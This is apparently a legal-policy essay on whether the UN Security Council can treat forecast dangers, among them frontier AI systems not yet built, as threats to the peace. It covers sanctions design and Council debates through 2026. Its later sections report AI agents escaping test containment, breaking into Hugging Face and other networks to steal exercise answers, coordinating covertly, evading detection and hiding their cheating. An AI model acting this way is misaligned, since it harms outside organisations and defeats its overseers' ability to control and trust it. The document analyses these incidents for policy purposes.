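National judges have been just as wary of predictions. In a British case about protesters at an airbase, which Baragwanath cites, Lord Radcliffe described decisions on nuclear arms as "part assessments of fact and part expectations and hopes". In 1985, Canadian peace groups argued that letting the United States test cruise missiles in Canada raised the risk of nuclear war. Canada's Supreme Court held that it could in principle review such government decisions, but dismissed the claim because nobody could prove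 how other states would react.

A court may also be unable to see the evidence. Baragwanath accepted that the Council often has to rely on confidential information, and few governments would give their intelligence to foreign judges. In practice, a court might be able to check only whether inspectors' published reports gave the Council's finding some support.

The Council's stated reasons therefore matter more when it acts on a forecast than when it responds to a war. When armies are fighting, anyone can see why the Council found a threat. If the Council gives no reason for a forecast, neither a court nor another government can test it. It is easier to check whether the Council made a finding at all. Judges reviewing the sanctions on Iran could have seen that the Council had not expressly determined that a threat existed, and they would not have needed to estimate how likely an Iranian bomb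 was.

A target state would find it hard to challenge the Council in court. Only states can be parties to disputes at the International Court of Justice, so it could not sue the UN there, and it could sue another state only with that state's consent. It would need a treaty dispute with another government, as Libya had. The General Assembly could instead ask the Court for an advisory opinion, and no state can veto such a request. The opinion would not bind the Council, but if the Court found no basis for the Council's determination, governments would have a strong excuse to stop enforcing it.

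### The veto works in both directions

The majority on the Lebanon tribunal relied on political limits, describing the Council's membership and voting rules as "an inherent system of internal checks". These rules stop the Council from acting on some weak forecasts, but the veto also blocks well-founded findings against a permanent member or its allies. De la Serna Galván argues that permanent members must vote in good faith, in keeping with their responsibility for peace, but nobody can enforce that duty.

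Đipalo (2018) argues in *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace* that the Council can also do wrong by failing to act. Under Article 39, the Council "shall determine" whether a threat exists, which Đipalo reads as an obligation. On this view, the Council broke international law in 2014 by not finding that the situation in Iraq was a threat while the armed group ISIL seized much of the country. The example is less clear than Đipalo suggests, because in August 2014 the Council adopted resolution 2170 under Chapter VII against ISIL and other groups.

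A duty to find threats would be even harder to apply to forecasts, because nobody could say when a suspected weapons programme had become dangerous enough that the Council had to recognise it as a threat. Đipalo also states the duty in a weaker form, as a duty to hold a discussion in order to reach a determination. The Council could meet that duty even when the evidence was too uncertain for a finding.

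A permanent member can also veto the removal of measures that have no end date, such as the sanctions on North Korea, without having to show that the original forecast still holds.

Sanctions can stay in place for reasons that have little to do with the original threat, as happened with Libya. Under resolution 748, the sanctions were to last until the Council decided that Libya had complied. The Council suspended them in April 1999, when Libya handed over the two suspects for trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands, but it did not lift them until September 2003. In the final weeks, France threatened a veto to get more compensation for the families of people killed in another bombing, that of a French airliner over Niger in 1989. The families had a serious grievance, but it had little bearing on whether Libya was still a danger.

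Governments can also refuse to comply. In June 1998, African leaders announced that they would stop enforcing the flight ban unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a third country. Both governments accepted one that August. Refusal worked better than Libya's lawsuit had, but relying on it is dangerous because governments can ignore a sound finding as easily as a mistaken one.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

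The Council can decide in advance what will happen if its members later disagree.

| Design | If members cannot agree | What one permanent member can do |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | Measures continue | Keep them by vetoing their removal |
| Scheduled review | Measures continue after a discussion | Keep them, but probably has to explain why |
| Expiry date | Measures end | End them by vetoing renewal |

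A review on its own is a weak remedy. Resolution 748 required one every 120 days, and for years the reviews led to no easing of the sanctions. An expiry date has more effect because supporters of the measures have to win a new vote to keep them. The Council's May 2000 arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea was for twelve months, and it lapsed the following year. In August 2023, thirteen members voted to renew the sanctions on Mali, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended.

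The Mali vote also shows the drawback of an expiry date. An ally of the target can end the measures even if the danger has grown, and a government that expects this may wait for them to expire. An expiry date reduces the harm from a false alarm but makes a missed threat more likely.

An expiry date is usually still the better choice for a finding that rests mainly on a prediction, because the evidence is likely to change. For the chemical plant, the Council could impose a two-year embargo and ask inspectors to report after eighteen months. If they found nerve gas, even a permanent member friendly to the target state would have trouble justifying a veto of the embargo's renewal. If they found only pesticide, the embargo would end without any government having to admit a mistake.

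The Council could also provide that the embargo ends as soon as inspectors certify that the plant is harmless. Members would vote on that condition at the start, when the governments that want the embargo still need support and so have a reason to compromise. But the inspectors would then decide when the embargo ends, so both sides would put heavy pressure on them.

### Is the Council making law?

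Some lawyers object that the Council becomes a legislator when it makes open-ended findings about general dangers. De la Serna Galván describes legislation as general, abstract rules that apply to anyone who meets the criteria and can be used repeatedly. The usual examples of Council legislation are resolutions 1373 and 1540, which imposed duties on every state. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the disarmament of Iraq do not fit De la Serna Galván's description, because each dealt with a particular situation.

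If the Council acts against a weapon that nobody has built yet, there may be no particular state to name, so it is likely to address its orders to all states. There may also be no event that would show the danger had passed. Fifteen governments could then set a permanent rule for all 193 UN members, 178 of which had no vote on it.

Defenders of the Council reply that states accepted its authority in Articles 24 and 25. The Lebanon tribunal made this argument, noting that Lebanon had helped draft the Charter and had accepted Chapter VII by joining the UN. The judges in *Tadić* acknowledged that the UN has no legislature, but thought the Council could still make binding decisions within its Charter powers.

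Members' consent to the Charter is a good answer to a state that denies the Council can bind it at all. It is a weaker defence of permanent general rules, because members promised to carry out decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Giorgio Malinverni, a judge on the European Court of Human Rights, relied on those words in 2012 to argue that the Council's powers have limits.

The objection therefore has more force when the Council makes a general rule than when it responds to a particular situation. A two-year embargo on one chemical plant responds to a situation, even if the danger lies in the future. A permanent ban on every plant that might one day make nerve gas is a general rule, which governments would normally negotiate as a treaty. If the harm might occur before they agree on one, the Council could order a temporary halt that expires on a fixed date, which would give governments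 a reason to finish the treaty.

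## Could AI systems that have not been built count as a threat to the peace?

The Security Council has discussed artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly since 2023 but has never determined that it is a threat to the peace. AI systems already in use have broken into outside computers, and the Council would have a respectable case for finding that danger to be a threat to the peace. Companies are also racing to build more capable systems, and some experts fear a future one that nobody could control. The Council would have a weak case for a finding about a system that does not exist yet.

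### What the Council has discussed

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global watchdog, according to Deccan Herald's *UN officials urge regulation of artificial intelligence*. At the second meeting, convened by the United States in December 2024, Guterres urged the Council to help establish international guardrails and warned that delay could increase the risks to peace, according to UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024).

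South Korea convened the third meeting in September 2025. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members broadly agreed that AI could threaten peace "if misused" but disagreed about the Council's role. Some wanted it to follow new technology closely to prevent threats. Others preferred the General Assembly and specialist bodies, and Russia did not want the Council to pre-empt talks already under way there.

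Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the 2025 meeting that some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five or perhaps ten years if current trends continued. He said that people might then irreversibly lose control of AI, and that governments should plan for such dangers "even if their probability is small", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

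France used its presidency of the Council to convene another meeting on 23 September 2026. It was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The meeting followed a summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

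Bengio, who by then co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that the dangers were "real and imminent". But in his next sentence, printed in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the future "remains uncertain and debated". Both statements can be true if more dangerous behaviour by AI agents is imminent but the worst outcomes are still disputed.

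The heads of two leading AI companies also spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI had already fallen short of that standard, since its agents had escaped from a test two months earlier.

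The five permanent members drew very different conclusions. Their positions appear in Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, and in two Chinese reports: Shang and Tan (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, and Xinhua (2026), *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*.

| Member | Main point | Who should make the rules |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI's abilities must not outrun people's ability to understand and control them | Governments together, within the UN |
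| Britain | The companies' warnings are right | Governments, through a single set of global standards |
| China | Countries need better emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks | Governments, with the UN as the main channel |
| Russia | People must keep control of what AI does | Each state for itself, with talks by consensus |
| United States | Worries about control are "not a reason to pause" development | No new global body |

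Britain planned to pursue its standards through the G20, a group of large economies it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

### Did anyone use the language of Article 39?

Published accounts of these meetings do not mention any resolution on AI safety or any member asking for a determination. Bengio used the word "threat" as an expert. A month after the meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called models that act outside their designers' limits "une menace bien réelle" (a very real threat), but he did so in a magazine article, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026).

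France argued in the Council that AI makes expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks more accessible, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities. That is a good reason to discuss AI, but it does not establish a threat under Article 39, because the Council can discuss a danger without finding that it threatens the peace, as it did with Ethiopia's dam.

The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Guterres said that AI had started an uncontrolled race and that the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technology from destabilising international peace. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for common ways to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and for a framework to manage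 its risks under independent oversight. He was describing a danger that the Council should prevent, which is closer to the aim in Article 1(1) than to a claim that a threat already exists.

In *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the Center on International Cooperation concludes that AI's implications for determinations under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". It attributes the Council's difficulties partly to the fact that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the Council has already found threats without naming who was responsible. Governments' reluctance to say what a finding on AI would cover seems at least as important.

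The Center also suggests that repeated Council debates help to form customary law. This is plausible for phrases such as "meaningful human control", which many governments use about weapons. It is much less plausible for Article 39, because governments have not yet taken a position on how the article applies to AI for others to adopt or reject.

### Three dangers and four questions

The speakers in September often moved between present incidents, the competition among developers and an eventual catastrophe. The Council would have to separate these three subjects, because the evidence for each is different.

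| Question | Systems in use | The race to build more capable systems | A system nobody has built |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists already? | Agents that have broken into outside computers | Competing companies and governments, with money and research staff | Only its less capable predecessors |
| Which steps are missing? | An intrusion serious enough to disturb relations between states | A much more dangerous system and a failure to control it | The system, a loss of control and a way to cause mass harm |
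| How likely is the harm? | More intrusions are likely, but the chance of a grave one is unclear | Unknown, though developers themselves take it seriously | Experts disagree widely |
| How soon could it come? | At any time | Possibly within a few years | Perhaps within a decade, perhaps never |

### Intrusions by AI agents

From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past barriers meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise OpenAI had set them. The UN's scientific panel found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days.

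Other cases became public around the same time:

- OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software.
- Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests.
- On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

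Barrot adds that versions of Claude entered a company's network without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. He also thinks it is naive to assume that governments know about every incident.

This is better evidence than the Council has had in several weapons cases. It had to guess at a hidden programme in Iraq, and nobody could confirm the allegation of atomic research in Spain. Here, the companies admitted much of what happened, and Hugging Face kept a detailed record of what the agents did.

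However, the harm was much less serious than the behaviour. None of these accounts describes deaths or the failure of an essential service. To determine that a threat to the peace exists, the Council would have to explain how an intrusion could endanger peace between states and not just a company's property.

An AI system would most plausibly threaten the peace through a government's mistake. If an agent escaped from a test in one country and entered a foreign army's network during a crisis, the army's commanders might mistake this for an attack by the agent's home government and retaliate. Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect that the United States had ordered its agent's intrusion. A rival might have been less willing to accept that no one had ordered it.

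The United States and China seem to take this possibility seriously. Before their presidents met in Washington in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents.

An agent that hides its actions would make a mistaken retaliation more likely, because investigators would need longer to establish that nobody had ordered an attack, and commanders in a crisis might not wait. Bengio told the Council that the agents had tried to evade detection and had altered their answers to hide their cheating.

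The Council would most need to know how often an AI agent would attack an outside network on its own initiative, and a handful of incidents is too few to show this. Bengio wants a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Without them, companies may count different events as incidents.

### The race to build more capable systems

Evidence of the race is easy to find. Altman and Amodei lead two of the competitors, and Guterres attributes the race to commercial interests and rivalry between states. The day before the Council met, President Donald Trump said that the United States would reject efforts to control AI as it tries to stay ahead of China.

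It is harder to show that the competition makes an accident or conflict more likely, for example by making developers less careful. Barrot points out that the summer's intrusions happened although OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make their models more secure. The intrusions show that those promises were not enough, but the companies might have made the same mistakes without rivals. Bengio told the Council that developers say the race prevents them from slowing down. He disagrees ("They can," he said), but if the developers mean it, they are admitting that competition affects how much risk they accept.

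The incidents are stronger evidence than the speeches. Statements against a speaker's own interest are usually good evidence, and here the people building the systems are giving the warning, whereas in the nuclear cases the government under suspicion generally denied that its programme was dangerous to others. But a warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises its power, and Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect "a marketing stunt".

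The speed of AI development affects how long the Council can wait. In 2025 Bengio told the Council that many researchers feared progress would accelerate as companies began to use AI to advance AI research. According to Xinhua, Amodei warned a year later that people could lose control of AI if its abilities grew faster than developers' ability to control it. These warnings are about what may happen and do not show how fast AI systems are improving now.

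AI developers hold much of the evidence on that question. To base a finding on the race to build these systems, the Security Council would need information that companies have a commercial reason to keep from each other.

### A system nobody has built

A future system that escaped human control would be a prospective threat because nobody has built it, and a probabilistic one because building it might not lead to disaster. The Council would still need present facts to satisfy Article 39, but today it could prove only facts about existing agents or the race to build such a system. A separate finding about the future system would add only a prediction.

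Nobody knows when such a system might appear. Bengio's 2025 estimate of five to ten years was for AI that surpasses most people at most mental tasks, and it depended on current trends continuing. He told the Council at the same meeting that he had no crystal ball, according to the United Nations transcript. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and which more than 100 independent experts were helping to write. The report calls the future of the most advanced AI uncertain and says that both very positive and very negative outcomes are possible.

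Forecasts of this kind concern what AI will be able to do. To work out the chance of a catastrophe, the Council would also have to estimate how likely people are to lose control of such a system. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the system appearing by 2030 at 20% and the chance of then losing control of it at 1%, while a second expert puts them at 65% and 20%.

| | First expert | Second expert |
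|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system appears | 20% | 65% |
| Chance of losing control if it does | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of both | 0.2% | 13% |

The second expert's result is 65 times as high as the first's. Their disagreement over when the system will appear accounts for about a threefold difference, and their disagreement over control accounts for a twentyfold one. Research on whether people can control very capable systems would therefore do more to resolve the dispute than better forecasts of AI progress.

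Uncertainty about when a danger would arise would not by itself stop the Council from acting. It acted against Iran's uranium enrichment when a usable arsenal was probably years away. But scientists knew how enriched uranium could become a bomb and what the bomb would do. Nobody can yet describe in comparable detail how a future AI system would escape control, or how much harm would follow.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

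In September, Barrot compared the state of AI to the dawn of the atomic age and said that governments must now regulate AI as they had the atom. Both technologies have peaceful and harmful uses, and states want the benefits badly enough to resist controls. But the differences between them matter more for a determination under Article 39.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Amount and enrichment of material | None that governments have agreed on |
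| Inspectorate | IAEA | None with comparable powers |
| Main treaty | NPT | None |
| Obvious warning sign | A test explosion | A serious incident, if anyone reports it |
| Where the leading work takes place | In the cases before the Council, mostly states without a veto | Mainly the United States and China |

Inspectors could measure how far Iran's enrichment exceeded the limit in the 2015 deal. Governments have no similar number for AI. They could limit the computing power that developers use to train a model, since large data centres are hard to hide, but better methods may produce the same abilities with less computing. They could also rely on tests of what a model can do, but the results depend on the tests' design, and a developer may later find new ways to use the model.

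AI is also easier to spread than nuclear material. Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, which is impossible with uranium, and run the model on as many machines as they can afford. An inspector who has accounted for every known copy cannot be sure that there are no others. It was similarly difficult to prove that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material, but a copy of a model is much smaller and so harder to find.

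AI would be easier for the Council to assess in one respect, because a loss of control can happen without anyone intending it, whereas the disputes over Iran and Iraq were largely about what their governments secretly intended. The risk is more like that of an accidental missile launch or an unsafe laboratory. The Council could ask how well a developer can contain and monitor its systems, which experts can investigate if the developer gives them access.

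Bengio and Amodei want technical ways for states to check what others are building. At the 2025 meeting, Bengio compared this to the verification of nuclear agreements and said work on software and hardware was under way. Those tools could support an inspectorate, but governments would still have to create one. The inspectors in Iraq got their widest powers because the Council imposed those powers on a defeated country, so their case is not a model for dealing with the United States or China.

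Either of these states could veto a determination that its companies were threatening the peace. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the two countries as divided over whether the technology needs global guardrails. China is more open to rules made through the UN, but it might not accept coercive measures against its own developers.

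### The case for and against a finding

Supporters of a determination would do best to base their case on current testing rather than on a future system. They could ask the Council to find that developers are testing AI agents that can attack computer networks, that the developers cannot reliably contain these agents, and that this threatens the peace. The source of the danger would be specific, and the summer's incidents would be evidence of it. An agent could escape and attack an important network, and a government could then retaliate by mistake. Supporters would not need to show that this harm was imminent, because the Charter does not require it.

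A finding would also not oblige the Council to impose sanctions. The Council could instead order states to make their companies report serious incidents. This would be worthwhile even if the estimated risk were very low, by the same reasoning used earlier to compare an embargo with inspections. Resolution 1540 is a precedent for imposing duties on every state in response to a general danger. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for incident reporting or notification, so the order would have some support among developers.

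Opponents can answer that no intrusion reported so far has caused a confrontation between states. A broken test environment could plausibly lead to a war, but that is still conjecture. A finding about AI agents everywhere would probably have no clear end, and could make the Council a legislator for a technology that most governments are still learning about. If the feared harm did not follow, governments might take the Council's next warning less seriously.

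Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has also warned against fear-based accounts of AI. His warning deserves some weight because the agents had attacked his company. He wanted more openness about incidents and wider access to AI tools, and he considered unequal access to powerful AI a greater risk than its power alone.

The strongest objection to determining that unbuilt AI systems are a threat to the peace is that the Council may not need to do so to take the best measure, which is to require incident reports. It could require them under Article 24, if Pobjie is right that the article allows binding but non-coercive orders. A determination would mainly add the power to coerce, and the United States and China could veto any attempt to use that power against them.

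The incidents of 2026 fit the lower test, "likely to endanger", better than they fit Article 39. They show that a source of danger exists and provide some evidence of how it behaves, but their link to international conflict is weak. The case for a determination would be much stronger if an intrusion cut off a country's electricity, or if two governments blamed each other for one.

### What the Council can do without a finding

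The Council could begin with an investigation under Article 34, which covers any situation that "might lead to international friction". An American company's AI agent in an Australian government database plausibly meets that description. Investigators could establish how the agents escaped, how long their makers took to notice and which other networks they entered.

Investigators would need good records. Delangue proposed making companies share full agent traces, which are step-by-step logs of what an agent did. Without such a duty, investigators would depend on what companies and governments chose to send them, as the sub-committee on Spain did in 1946. A permanent member could probably also veto the investigation.

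The UN's scientific panel can partly avoid this problem, because it has already examined the July intrusion without needing the Council's permission. Council members may also give its findings more weight than a government's intelligence, since they have tended to prefer facts from a UN source.

A presidential statement would need the consent of all fifteen members. Global Issues' *Ambassadors mark 9/11 with counter-terrorism push on AI and drones* (2026) reports tense talks over the wording on technology in a September statement on terrorism, a subject on which members usually agree more easily. When the members cannot reach consensus, a smaller group can issue its own statement. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece jointly issued one on AI and international peace on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

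The Council could use its conditional warning to North Korea before the 2006 nuclear test as a model. It could declare in advance that an AI agent's intrusion into a system that controls nuclear weapons would be a clear threat to international peace and security. Members could accept this without agreeing on how likely such an intrusion is or calling any company's present work a threat.

Regular expert briefings would be easier to arrange. The Center on International Cooperation recommends them partly because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new agenda item or committee for AI. Security Council Report (2026) finds the Council "not yet wired for purpose" on technology and proposes a working group to share information and analysis. A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Can conflict resolution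 keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026).

Briefings would be most useful if experts reported on the same things each time, such as the number of serious escapes and the results of standard tests, so that the Council could see whether the danger was growing. At present the Council hears mainly from prominent individuals after something has gone wrong, and it has no common record to judge the next warning against.

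The Secretary-General can also act alone under Article 99 by bringing to the Council any matter that "may threaten" peace. This is a lower standard than the "existence" of a threat, which Article 39 requires. A letter under Article 99 would put the danger formally before the Council. No member could veto the letter, but the Council would not have to act on it. When Guterres invoked the article over Gaza in December 2023, the United States vetoed the resulting draft resolution two days later. Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats in September 2026, but his term ends on 31 December, so the decision whether to send a letter about AI will probably fall to his successor.
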